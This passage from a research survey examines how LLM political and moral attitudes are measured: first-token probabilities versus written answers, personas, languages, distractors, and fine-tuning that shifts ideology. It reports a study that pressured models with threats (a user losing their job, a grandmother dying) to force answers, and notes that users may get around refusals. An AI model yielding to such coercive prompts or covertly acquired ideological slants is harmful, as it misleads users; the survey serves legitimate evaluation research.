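| "I" | 0.55 | It declines to give an opinion |
| "Sure" | 0.35 | It chooses C 80% of the time and A 20% |
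| "A" | 0.06 | It chooses A |
| "C" | 0.03 | It chooses C |
| "B" | 0.01 | It chooses B |

A readout that renormalises over the letters gives A a share of 60%. But the probability of each written answer depends on every possible opening:

P(reply chooses C) = sum over first tokens of P(first token) × P(reply chooses C, given that token)

This is 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.03 = 0.31 for C and 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.13 for A. The model declines to answer more than half the time, and when it chooses, it usually chooses C. The letters gave the wrong result because they covered only the 10% of replies that begin with a letter.

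### Mismatch rates in 2024

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared written answers with probabilities for six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used 414 of the opinion questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected, each with the options in ten different orders. To read the written answers, they trained a classifier on replies they had labelled by hand, and it agreed with their labels 99% of the time.

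In the Llama 2 family, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The smallest model also refused to answer about half of the questions. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, but a considerable part remained without them.

Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in most cases. Showing them a made-up question with the answer "C" worked less well. With this example, "C" was the most probable letter about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32.1% under the strict single-letter instruction. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly across the letters, so the example affected the first token far more than the answer the model wrote.

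Opinion questions have no correct answers, so they can't show whether a model's first-token probabilities or its written answers are the better measure. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, therefore used MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question. The share of questions on which the two measures gave different answers ranged from 10.2% for a Mistral model to 56.8% for Google's Gemma 7B. Gemma got 30.2% of the questions right when scored by its first token, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but 50.8% when scored by its written answers. It usually began its response with "Answer:", and reading a later token helped only slightly. Reordering the options also changed the written answers less than the first-token answers, except in the Mistral model, where the two were about equally stable.

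According to the study, researchers had relied on first tokens because older models such as GPT-3 followed instructions poorly and their written replies were hard to interpret. Comparing the probabilities of the options was a sensible choice for those models. Instruction tuning then made the written replies usable and the first token less informative.

### Later measurements

These mismatch rates come from models from 2023 and early 2024, and refusals seem to have become less of a problem since then. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that political refusals were rare throughout its tests. Differences in how models format their replies still cause errors.

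*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) gave seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions short accounts of conflicts between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. It reported the total probability of the two answer letters. For the tuned version of GLM-4, a Chinese model, this total was about 0.00000003, because nearly all the probability was on a line break. This low total looked like a refusal, but when the researchers let the model write, all 15 replies were a line break followed by a letter in brackets. Another Chinese model, Yi 1.5, put 40% of its probability on an opening bracket.

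The researchers then supplied the line break or bracket themselves and read the next token. The letters now received at least 91% of the probability. For Yi, the uncorrected scores suggested that instruction tuning had made the model more favourable to China, but the corrected scores suggested that it had made the model less favourable.

Bladon and Bent also had the seven tuned models give their reasons in a sentence or two before choosing. For six of the seven, the probabilities of the final letters leaned the same way as in the forced choice, but the strength of the lean was much less stable. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1 in the forced choice but by only about 2 to 1 after giving reasons, and the letters it wrote were almost evenly split between the countries.

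A general version of this correction starts every reply with a fixed phrase, so that an answer letter is the natural next token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) found that this brought first-token accuracy close to the accuracy of written answers on tests whose questions have correct answers.

Starting the reply with "My answer is" seems to help less with political attitudes. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten open models predict how individuals in the United States and Germany had answered political surveys. They changed the options from words to letters and reversed their order, then measured how well each model's predictions agreed across these versions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.32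 when the reply started with "My answer is". The same models scored 0.76 when they answered freely and then classified their own answers.

A model's written answers can match its probabilities almost perfectly under strict conditions. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) told models to reply with one letter and showed them three arithmetic questions answered that way. They then compared the first-token probabilities with 100 written replies per question and found an average similarity of 0.98 out of 1. But a one-letter reply is itself sampled from those probabilities, so the result shows that the models followed the format, not that they would take the same position in an essay. Jian and colleagues limit their conclusion to questionnaires with fixed options.

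### Forced and open answers to the Political Compass

When a model is only allowed to answer with a letter, its written answer can match its probabilities even if it would not otherwise have taken a side. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters for the Political Compass quiz in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the quiz to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

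Ten models received the 62 statements with the usual four options, but without an instruction to pick one. Two Mistral models chose an option for 75.8% and 71.0% of the statements, and two of the Llama 2 models did so for 45.2% and 6.5%. One version of GPT-3.5 chose an option for one statement. The other version of GPT-3.5, both versions of GPT-4 and Zephyr never chose one.

The researchers labelled 100 of the other replies by hand and found that only six refused to answer. In 95, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion. Most still discussed the statement, with 63 arguing for both sides and 22 for one side. The quiz has no neutral option, so none of these replies fits its answer choices.

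The researchers then tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt included threats. The choice of instruction therefore affects which models a study can score.

Finally, they had GPT-3.5 and one of the Mistral models write about each statement, for example in a blog post. The prompt still told the models to agree or disagree clearly, so this tested the effect of open writing but not of letting the models stay neutral. They used ten wordings in each format and compared the majority answers. GPT-3.5 changed from agreeing to disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements and the Mistral model on 23. Neither changed from disagreeing to agreeing.

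Röttger and colleagues report that the open answers were generally more right-wing and more libertarian. For GPT-3.5, 66.6% of the changes that affected the economic scale were towards the right. A general tendency to disagree in open writing could explain this, because the political direction of a change from agreement to disagreement depends on which side the statement was on. In a hand-labelled sample of 200 open answers, 79% disagreed with the statement. The experiment is good evidence that the format changes a model's apparent politics, but it doesn't establish which format shows the model's real position, if it has one.

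The researchers recommend testing models in the situations that matter and limiting claims to those situations. According to *MillStone* (2025), a 2025 follow-up by Röttger and others used issues and templates from real chatbot conversations to create 2.49 million open-ended prompts for eight models. Newer models may also commit to one answer more readily, as those in Huang's free-text test did, but Huang had asked them to name one course of action.

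### Showing the model a questionnaire that someone has already answered

Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so it is difficult to force them to choose an answer. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Questionnaire Modeling, which instead shows the model the required form of answer.

They used the answers that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had given to an online voting guide. Each prompt listed 60 questions with one politician's yes-or-no answers, followed by a new statement, for example that innocent people need not worry about state security measures. The researchers renormalised the probabilities of "yes" and "no", repeated this for every politician and calculated:

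bias = average P(yes) − share of politicians who said yes

"Yes" and "no" were usually not among a base model's ten most probable tokens, but adding the 60 answers moved most of the probability to those two words. The instruction-tuned models already answered "yes" or "no", but their answers could reverse when the researchers reworded the statement. The table gives the standard deviation of the bias score across 50 wordings, in percentage points. A control condition replaced the politicians' answers with random ones.

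| Model | No earlier answers | Random answers | Politicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | – | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, tuned | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo 7B, base | – | 3.6 | 1.9 |

For the smaller models, random answers worked about as well as real ones, so the improvement came mostly from learning the format. The largest model also benefited from the content of the answers. Replacing real answers with random ones sometimes reversed the sign of a bias score. The last answer before the new statement had an especially strong influence.

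OLMo's base model had the most stable scores in the table, but only because it said "no" every time.

The method assumes that the influence of the earlier answers averages out over many respondents. It also treats the politicians' average as neutral. Members of parliament may differ from voters, and neither group's average is necessarily neutral. More importantly, a model that predicted every politician perfectly would have a measured bias of zero, whatever it would say without the earlier answers. The largest Llama model predicted 88.8% of the answers correctly, and its average bias was only 5.0 points in either direction. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could still be biased when it isn't given the earlier answers.

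The method is more useful for comparing a base model with its tuned version. About 30% of the politicians agreed that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's average probability of "yes" fell from about 51% before instruction tuning (21.0 points too high) to about 3% afterwards (26.5 points too low). Tuning changed the model's predictions, but the model could have become either less supportive of the statement or worse at recognising which politicians agreed.

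### What a probability means after reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the first token of a reply may not indicate anything about the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the tuned version of Gemma 4 gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on mathematics problems. Forcing the model to start with a much less probable token barely changed how often it reached the correct solution.

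A researcher can wait until the reasoning ends and read the probability of the answer there, as Ahnert and colleagues did. But that probability is conditional on one chain of reasoning, and the model could have produced a different one. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for the overall probability of an answer:

P(answer | question) = sum over chains of P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain)

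The probability that a model gives an answer after writing out its reasoning differs from the probability that it would give the same answer immediately. Calculating the probability after reasoning exactly would mean adding up the contributions of every possible chain of reasoning. There are far too many of these, so a researcher has to sample some and average the results.

Suppose a model is asked whether it is wrong to lie to a friend, and it writes out its reasoning before answering. In 70% of runs, the reasoning concludes that the lie is wrong, and the model then gives "wrong" a probability of 0.999. In the other 30%, the reasoning concludes that the lie is acceptable, and the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.001. Averaged over all runs, the probability of "wrong" is about 0.70, but in each run it is close to 0 or 1.

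A real model can give nearly all its probability to the verdict it writes, even when that verdict is wrong. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had models judge whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One model, gpt-oss-120b, had to write its reasoning before its verdict. Across 279 replies, the median probability of the verdict it wrote was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 of those replies, it judged that the evidence supported or refuted the claim when the correct verdict was "conflicting", and that word was never among the 20 most probable tokens. The model had already reached a verdict in its reasoning, so the final token only repeated it.

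For such models, reading probabilities no longer avoids sampling noise. In the example about lying, averaging the probabilities from ten chains is hardly more precise than counting ten written answers.

The researcher also has to average the probabilities rather than their log-odds. Averaging the log-odds in the example and converting the result back gives 94% instead of 70%, because near-certainty within each chain then counts as strong support overall. A similar effect may explain one of Bladon and Bent's results. After GLM-4 had given its reasons, its average log-odds leaned against China by 2.47, or about 12 to 1, although its written choices were nearly balanced.

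Researchers can also measure a model's answer partway through its reasoning. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) treats the probabilities after each part of the reasoning as a sequence that shows how the answer develops. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) interrupted models after each sentence and made them answer. The answer was typically settled long before the reasoning ended.

Reasoning doesn't change most moral verdicts, at least in short tests. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five leading models on 100 moral scenarios with their reasoning modes on and off, asking each question three times. The majority verdict changed in 1% of the scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in up to 9% for the others. Claude's verdicts may have rarely changed because it hardly reasoned, using only 33 reasoning tokens on average, compared with 2,639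 for Qwen3.5.

Averaging over chains doesn't remove the effects of the question's form either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on moral dilemmas and found that their verdicts changed in 17% to 23% of cases when the researchers asked for the verdicts in a different way.

### Tendencies that the written answer conceals

Probabilities can still show how strongly a model favours an answer when its written answers don't. A model that always writes its most probable answer will write "yes" whether the probability of "yes" is 51% or 99%. Probabilities can also reveal a lean in a model that declines to answer. *Silenced Biases* (2025) argues that refusals can hide biased preferences from standard tests. Auditors have good reason to look for these preferences, because users may get around the refusals, or the same lean may affect tasks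 that don't trigger them.

The argument about degrees is weaker for instruction-tuned models. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time. It answered "A" in all 200 runs, although it could state the right percentages when asked. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it switched to "B", so its answers reflected which option should be more likely but not by how much.

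Jang and colleagues found that base models also missed the target, but by less than their tuned versions in all three families they compared. In one family with public intermediate versions, the error grew at every stage of tuning. A probability of 0.99 in a tuned model may therefore be a result of tuning, which concentrates probability on one option, rather than a sign of a firmly held view.

The argument about concealed tendencies has a different weakness. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.03, "B" 0.01, and the remaining 0.96 to the opening of a refusal. A is three times as likely as B, but this does not necessarily mean that the model agrees with A. A person who grew up hearing a racist joke may think of the punchline at once and refuse to repeat it because they find it repugnant. We would be wrong to treat the punchline as their real opinion and the refusal as a disguise. Röttger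 and colleagues similarly argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, that side is a poor basis for conclusions about its values.

A refusal may not express a view, since developers can train a model to decline a topic whatever it would otherwise say. To test whether the lean towards A is more than an association, a researcher could give the model tasks on the same topic that it doesn't refuse, such as summarising a debate or editing a speech. If the model consistently favours A's side in those tasks, a concealed attitude becomes a more plausible explanation. If the lean appears only when the researcher excludes every other reply, it is evidence only of what the model would write under that restriction.

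## Whether the score holds across personas, languages and tasks

Most studies of models' politics ask a question with little or no context and treat the answer as the model's default view, the position it takes when nobody asks it to take another. This works only if the model has a view before the conversation starts and a bare prompt doesn't change it. The approach seems natural because interviewers also try not to influence the people they question.

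A rival account comes from Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, who doesn't settle on one character in advance. The model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and the range narrows as the conversation continues. On this account, a bare prompt is not a neutral condition. It is one more context, which happens to fit many characters:

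P(yes | prompt) = sum over characters of P(character | prompt) × P(yes | character, prompt)

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether cities should cap rents. The model has a 70% chance of answering as a left-leaning character, who says "yes" 90% of the time, and a 30% chance of answering as a right-leaning one, who says "yes" 10% of the time. The score is the overall probability of "yes", which is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If the prompt mentions that the speaker owns three flats, the left-leaning share might fall to 20% and the score to 0.26. The score falls because right-leaning characters are now more likely to answer, even though no character's opinion about rents has changed.

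The two accounts can lead to the same conclusion about a well-trained assistant. If training makes one assistant character far more probable than any other, that character could have a stable default view. Shanahan also allows, in *Large Language Models*, a shorter statement of the role-play view, that systems might change in ways that make it more legitimate to attribute beliefs to them literally. We need experiments to find out how closely today's models resemble a single character.

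### Personas and political labels

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of personas. Seven instruction-tuned models took the Political Compass quiz as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a national athletics coach from Sri Lanka. Each model took the quiz three times as each person, once with the description alone, once with the label "right-authoritarian" added, and once with "left-libertarian" added.

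With only the persona description, most positions fell in the left-libertarian quadrant for every model. Depending on the model, the positions covered 14% to 49% of the map. A second collection of 20,000 personas gave similar results. This is some evidence that the lean persists across personas. However, nobody knows how real people who fit these descriptions would have answered, so part of the lean could come from the personas.

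The labels moved the models much further. The table shows the average change in points. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards the authoritarian end.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label, economic | Right-authoritarian label, social | Left-libertarian label, economic | Left-libertarian label, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
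| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The three largest models moved roughly three to six times as far under the right-authoritarian label as under the left-libertarian one. They started on the left-libertarian side, so they had less room to move in that direction. The difference therefore doesn't show that they adopt right-wing personas more readily.

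Three of the small models moved to the economic right when the label was "left-libertarian". Bernardelle and colleagues do not establish why. The models may have reacted more to "libertarian" than to "left", and in American politics "libertarian" usually implies support for free markets.

Rewording the prompt had a much smaller effect than the labels did. It moved Llama 3.1 70B's average position by 0.40 points on the economic scale and 0.54 on the social scale, while the right-authoritarian label moved it by 4.67 and 7.18.

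A change in a model's answers after a political label is added to its persona is weak evidence against a default view, because a socialist can also fill in a questionnaire as a conservative would. Changes the prompt didn't ask for are more informative. Among the personas without an added label, those connected with business answered further to the right and those connected with history further to the left. The differences were concentrated in a few statements, such as those about regulating companies and selling drinking water. Some persona descriptions contained political hints, such as an interest in anarcho-syndicalism, so the study can't isolate the effect of occupation.

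The method of steering matters as much as the model. Bianchi and colleagues first put political instructions in the system prompt, which tells a model how to behave throughout a conversation. Most of their models, including GPT-4.1, barely changed their answers, even when the instructions set out left-wing or right-wing positions on nine topics. Including four example questions with answers on those topics in the user's message had a larger effect, mainly on economic questions, and the effect grew with the number of examples.

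Bianchi and colleagues then reversed the test questions, so that "yes" meant the less liberal answer. Most models shifted in the opposite direction from the one expected. The researchers suspect that the models had been trained on similar questionnaires. The pattern could also arise if the models became more or less likely to say "yes" whatever the question meant. Only Gemma 2 and the two small GPT-5 models shifted as they would if their political position had changed.

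In a final experiment with both versions of the questions and nine examples, the GPT-5 models shifted in all six languages tested. Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English, although a persona label had moved it by five to seven points in the study by Bernardelle and colleagues. The two studies used different questionnaires as well as different steering methods, so it isn't clear which explains the gap. But a study that tried only one method could have described the model as rigid or highly malleable, depending on the method.

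### The same question in another language

If a model's answer changes with the language, the change may reflect a real cultural difference that the model has learned, or errors in how it interprets some of the words. Early work found many such errors. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) applied the moral-direction method of Schramowski and colleagues to Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. The correlation between a multilingual model's scores and people's ratings ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across the languages.

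Scores that correlate well overall can still be badly wrong for individual sentences. The multilingual model gave "Pure poison" a score of −0.69 but gave the German equivalent, "Pures Gift", 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. A model trained only on German gave the German phrase −0.61. Many sentences with the German verb for strangling also got very positive scores, for no obvious reason.

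Hämmerl and colleagues also compared the models with people from several countries on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how much people care about values such as fairness, loyalty and purity. They had to rephrase many items because the models reacted to individual negative words. None of the models reproduced the average human pattern, and the differences between languages did not reliably follow cultural differences. As a sanity check, the researchers repeated the test on a version without the tuning that makes sentence representations useful, and its scores were inconsistent. This supports their claim that the main scores were not arbitrary, but it does not rule out other problems.

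Current models understand these languages far better, so *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) could test whether models are more tolerant of acts such as bribery in languages whose speakers live with unreliable institutions. Six leading models rated short scenarios from 1 to 5 in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali.

Fifteen explicit scenarios described situations in which an institution had failed, and 15 ambiguous ones described the same situations without mentioning the failure. Nine control scenarios covered private matters, such as deceiving a friend, where institutions make no difference. Answers to the control scenarios should also vary between languages if language affected moral answers in general, but they should vary less than answers to the other 30 scenarios if experience of institutions was responsible.

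Powdthavee registered the main predictions in advance. In the first study, which used explicit wording, none of them held. In the second study, the ambiguous scenarios varied more between languages than the control scenarios (p = 0.007), but the main registered comparison, between ambiguous and explicit scenarios, was not significant (p = 0.086). Powdthavee suggests that explicit wording triggers a uniform response learned in safety training. This explanation requires a difference between the explicit and ambiguous scenarios, which the second study did not establish.

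Translation could also account for some of the variation. The explicit and control scenarios had both a direct and a more natural translation, while the ambiguous ones had only a direct translation. If the researcher averaged ratings over the two translations, the effects of particular wordings would partly cancel out in the explicit and control scenarios but not in the ambiguous ones.

The link to real institutions is weaker still. Across all 36 pairs of languages, differences in the ratings of ambiguous scenarios correlated at only 0.16 with differences in the quality of institutions (p = 0.206). The correlation rose to 0.52 when Powdthavee excluded Chinese, but he decided to do so after seeing the results. A registered test found a stronger correlation for ambiguous than for explicit scenarios (p = 0.036), but this test overstates the evidence because it treats the 36 pairs as independent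 when they come from only nine languages.

The average moral rating in this study depended only slightly on the language. The standard deviation between languages did not exceed 0.35 points on the five-point scale in any of the 30 institutional scenarios. However, the ratings are averages over six models, so opposite changes in different models would cancel out.

### When irrelevant text changes the verdict

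A persona or a language might give a model a legitimate reason to answer differently, but a bad smell in an unrelated story does not. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short texts with such irrelevant details before moral questions. Ten texts were pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from a duty.

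One study tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, partly on the scenarios by Scherrer and colleagues. For those scenarios, it took the probabilities of the answer letters and averaged them over both orders of the options. In the ambiguous scenarios, adding a text changed the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the type of text.

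These averages ignore the direction of the change, so any sensitivity to extra text raises them. Comparing unpleasant texts with neutral ones shows how much of the effect comes from the unpleasant content. In the clear cases, unpleasant texts lowered Llama 3.2's probability of choosing the moral action by 30 points compared with no text. But no model's probability was more than 9 points lower with an unpleasant text than with a neutral one. At least two thirds of Llama's drop therefore came from adding a story of any kind.

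The results were different when the models judged other people's behaviour in 500 everyday situations. Unpleasant texts raised Gemma 3's probability of "wrong" by 48 points compared with no text and by 53 points compared with a neutral text, so here the emotional content was clearly responsible. In longer dilemmas from an online forum, the texts still changed the verdicts, but the direction usually differed between models.

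GPT-4.1 was consistently less sensitive than the small models, so the largest figures probably don't apply to leading systems. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and neither did reasoning, which was tested in only one small model. After a story about an untidy roommate, that model's reasoning included the possibility that the person in the scenario was in a bad mood and would act accordingly. The model seems to have predicted what such a person would do instead of answering which action to choose. This fits the role-play account and may explain why the story affected its answers.

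### Abstract values, concrete cases and writing tasks

Someone who says that fairness matters more than loyalty should generally judge cheating more harshly than disloyalty. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models' abstract values and concrete judgements are linked in this way. In each of up to 200 conversations, GPT-4 or Claude 2.1 completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and rated 68 concrete violations, such as an athlete taking a shortcut to win a marathon.

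Within each test, the models' answers about the same value were on average about as consistent as people's, although Claude's questionnaire answers were much less consistent. Nunes and colleagues then used the questionnaire scores to predict the ratings of concrete cases. For people, the scores accounted for 17% to 38% of the variation in the ratings, and the matching value was always a significant predictor. The scores accounted for at most 10% of the variation for Claude and 6% for GPT-4, and the matching value usually did not predict the ratings. Nunes and colleagues call this conflict between stated values and concrete judgements hypocrisy, but they don't use the word to imply an intention to deceive.

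The comparison is not entirely fair, because the human figures come from differences between people with different values and the model figures from differences between runs of the same model. A model with one fixed and perfectly coherent set of values would differ between runs only by chance. Those chance differences in its questionnaire answers would not predict its answers on the concrete cases, so the study would classify this model as a hypocrite too.

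The runs differed in more than random ways, since Claude's ratings of related violations rose and fell together. But this would also happen if Claude rated everything a little more harshly in some runs. The result shows that differences between runs in Claude's questionnaire answers did not carry over to its verdicts on cases. To test whether the model's values carry over to its verdicts, a researcher would have to compare models that answer the questionnaire differently, or change one model's stated values and see whether its verdicts change with them.

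Writing tasks are closer than questionnaires to what people use chatbots for. Röttger and others built *IssueBench* (2025), a collection of open-ended prompts, from real conversations. It combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates for writing requests. It defines an issue bias as a consistent tendency to express a supportive, neutral or opposing stance. With thousands of templates per issue, a researcher can check whether a model takes the same stance in a blog post as in a speech. According to Bernardelle and colleagues, tests with the benchmark found persistent biases that vary by issue.

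This is better evidence about a model's effect on its users than any multiple-choice score. It does not by itself establish an ideology, because a model could always write in favour of a carbon tax and against immigration without any connection between the two positions. Not every issue bias is a fault, and *IssueBench* acknowledges that people would want a model to take a consistent position on some issues.

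### Training on one topic and testing on others

An ideology connects opinions on different topics. One way to look for such connections is to change a model's answers on one topic and see whether its answers on other topics change too. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) did this by fine-tuning three copies of GPT-4.1, which means giving them a short period of additional training. All three copies were trained on the same 200 economics questions, but one was given right-leaning answers, one left-leaning answers and one balanced answers. The answers were in dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians.

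The copies then chose between a left-wing and a right-wing answer to 159 questions on other subjects, from criminal justice to relationships. Six language models from different companies judged which answer was left-wing without seeing the researchers' labels, and 92% of their judgements matched those labels. The table shows how often each copy chose the left-wing answer, with changes calculated from unrounded figures.

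| Training | Right-wing answer first | Left-wing answer first | Average | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.70 | – |
| Right-leaning | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.42 | −0.27 |
| Balanced | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.10 |
| Left-leaning | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 | +0.16 |

Right-leaning training also made the model more likely to choose whichever answer came first. Using only the first answer order, as the researchers initially did, would have exaggerated the model's move to the right. It would also have hidden the effect of balanced training, because the copy trained that way and the original both score 0.61 in that order.

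Whether left-leaning or right-leaning training appears to have the larger effect also depends on the baseline. Right-leaning training had the larger effect compared with the original model (0.27 against 0.16), but left-leaning training did compared with the balanced copy (about 0.26 against 0.17). The balanced copy is the better baseline for the effect of political content, because it too was trained to write academic answers about economics. It may have moved to the right because even-handed answers are to the right of a model that starts on the left.

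The balanced copy matters even more on the Political Compass. Graham and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters in both orders and scored the most probable answers. The economic score rose from −8.38 in the original model to −4.00 after right-leaning training and −3.50 after balanced training. The shift of more than four points after right-leaning training is therefore no evidence that the right-leaning content made a difference.

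Graham and colleagues' results are harder to explain away. They had GPT-4.1 rate open-ended answers in ten subject areas from 0 for right-wing to 1 for left-wing. Right-leaning training lowered the average rating by 0.20, left-leaning training raised it by 0.20, and balanced training lowered it by 0.05. On questions about hobbies and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, right-leaning and left-leaning training changed the average by only −0.02 and +0.05, respectively. Three other models rated the political answers similarly.

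Training on musical taste had comparable effects. One copy was trained on 100 answers that favoured country music, written in a tone meant to suggest a conservative, working-class American. Its compass position moved from −8.38 to 3.38 on the economic scale and from −8.10 to 6.10 on the social scale. Its closest match on a German voting guide changed from the Greens to the far-right AfD.

These results show that the model's answers on different topics are connected, which is part of what an ideology requires. Finding a connection between tasks is an advance, because compass scores had not predicted how versions of RoBERTa handled hate speech. But something other than political beliefs could explain the connection. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what sort of person would give the training answers and then answers as that person, though they leave the cause open.

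Some of the connection comes from words such as "left" and "right" rather than from economic opinions, which give no reason to prefer one physical direction over another. The researchers asked 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose right, clockwise or a similar option 47% of the time. This rose to 54% after right-leaning economics training and fell to 42% after left-leaning training.

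Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics answers moved its answers on criminal justice to the right by 0.31, but putting five such answers in the prompt moved them slightly to the left, by 0.11. With left-leaning economics answers, the two methods had almost the same effect on criminal justice, 0.19 and 0.18. Whether a model seems to have connected views across topics can therefore depend on whether a researcher pushes it left or right.

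### How much stability an attribution needs

People's attitudes vary with context too. Shaw and colleagues took their idea from situationism, the view that small features of a situation often explain behaviour better than character does. In the studies they cite, people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they could hear a lawnmower. If we still attribute attitudes to people, it seems unfair to deny them to a model because an irrelevant story changes its answers.

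The reply is right that perfect stability is too strict a standard, but it doesn't show that models are as stable as people. Shaw and colleagues tested only models, and the older experiments measured helping, not moral verdicts. Some critics of situationism also dispute the experiments, while others argue that stable virtues exist but are rare. And an unpleasant smell that makes someone judge a friend harshly doesn't change who is judging, whereas a model's context may change which character is answering.

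A more useful standard is whether irrelevant changes are small compared with the difference a study wants to report. Suppose models' scores for supporting a policy have a standard deviation of 0.10 between models, and each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.15 between contexts. If every model is tested in n independent contexts, the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between models is:

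reliability = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.15² / n)

With one context, the reliability is 0.31, so most of the apparent differences between models come from the context. With ten contexts, it is 0.82. Averaging makes the comparison between models more trustworthy, but each model's scores still vary just as much from one context to another. An average of 0.66 could come from a mild preference in every context or from strong, opposite preferences in different ones, so the study also has to report the spread across contexts.

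Agreement between contexts needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. A model that says "no" to 90% of questions, regardless of their content, will give the same answer in two contexts 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If the observed agreement is 85%, it is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 17%, of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Which contexts a score must hold across depends on who is supposed to hold the attitude. If it is the assistant character, the score must stay the same across languages, rewording and irrelevant stories, but it can change when the model is told to play someone else. If it is the underlying model, the score must also stay the same when the character changes. The large models tested by Bernardelle and colleagues would not meet this requirement on the Political Compass, because a two-word label moved their social scores by about seven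 points on a 20-point scale.

People's abstract values explained less than half of the variation in their concrete judgements, so a model's questionnaire score need not predict everything the model writes. But it should at least predict the model's behaviour in another task better than the average score of other models does. Otherwise the score contains no useful information about that particular model.

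## Whether moral answers depend on moral content inside the model

A model's answer can stay the same across personas, languages and tasks and still depend on something other than morality. Suppose a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" more often than with "wrong". This may be because the sentence is about theft and a child's life. But it may also be because the sentence calls for a judgement of someone's conduct, as one about table manners could, or because it ends in "morally", which may make certain continuations more likely whatever comes before it. The probabilities alone don't show which of these explains the result.

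In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini separated these explanations by intervening on the parts of a model that produce the answer. They tested 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were instruction-tuned.

### Pairs that separate morality from other standards

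The researchers wrote minimal pairs of short phrases, each with a better and a worse version. In moral pairs, the two versions differ in matters such as harm or honesty. Other normative pairs also concern what someone does, but the standard is prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or good reasoning. Descriptive pairs do not concern anyone's conduct.

| Kind of pair | Words in common | Better version | Worse version | Pairs kept |
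|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | "… a crying child at the playground" | "Comforting" | "Mocking" | 80 |
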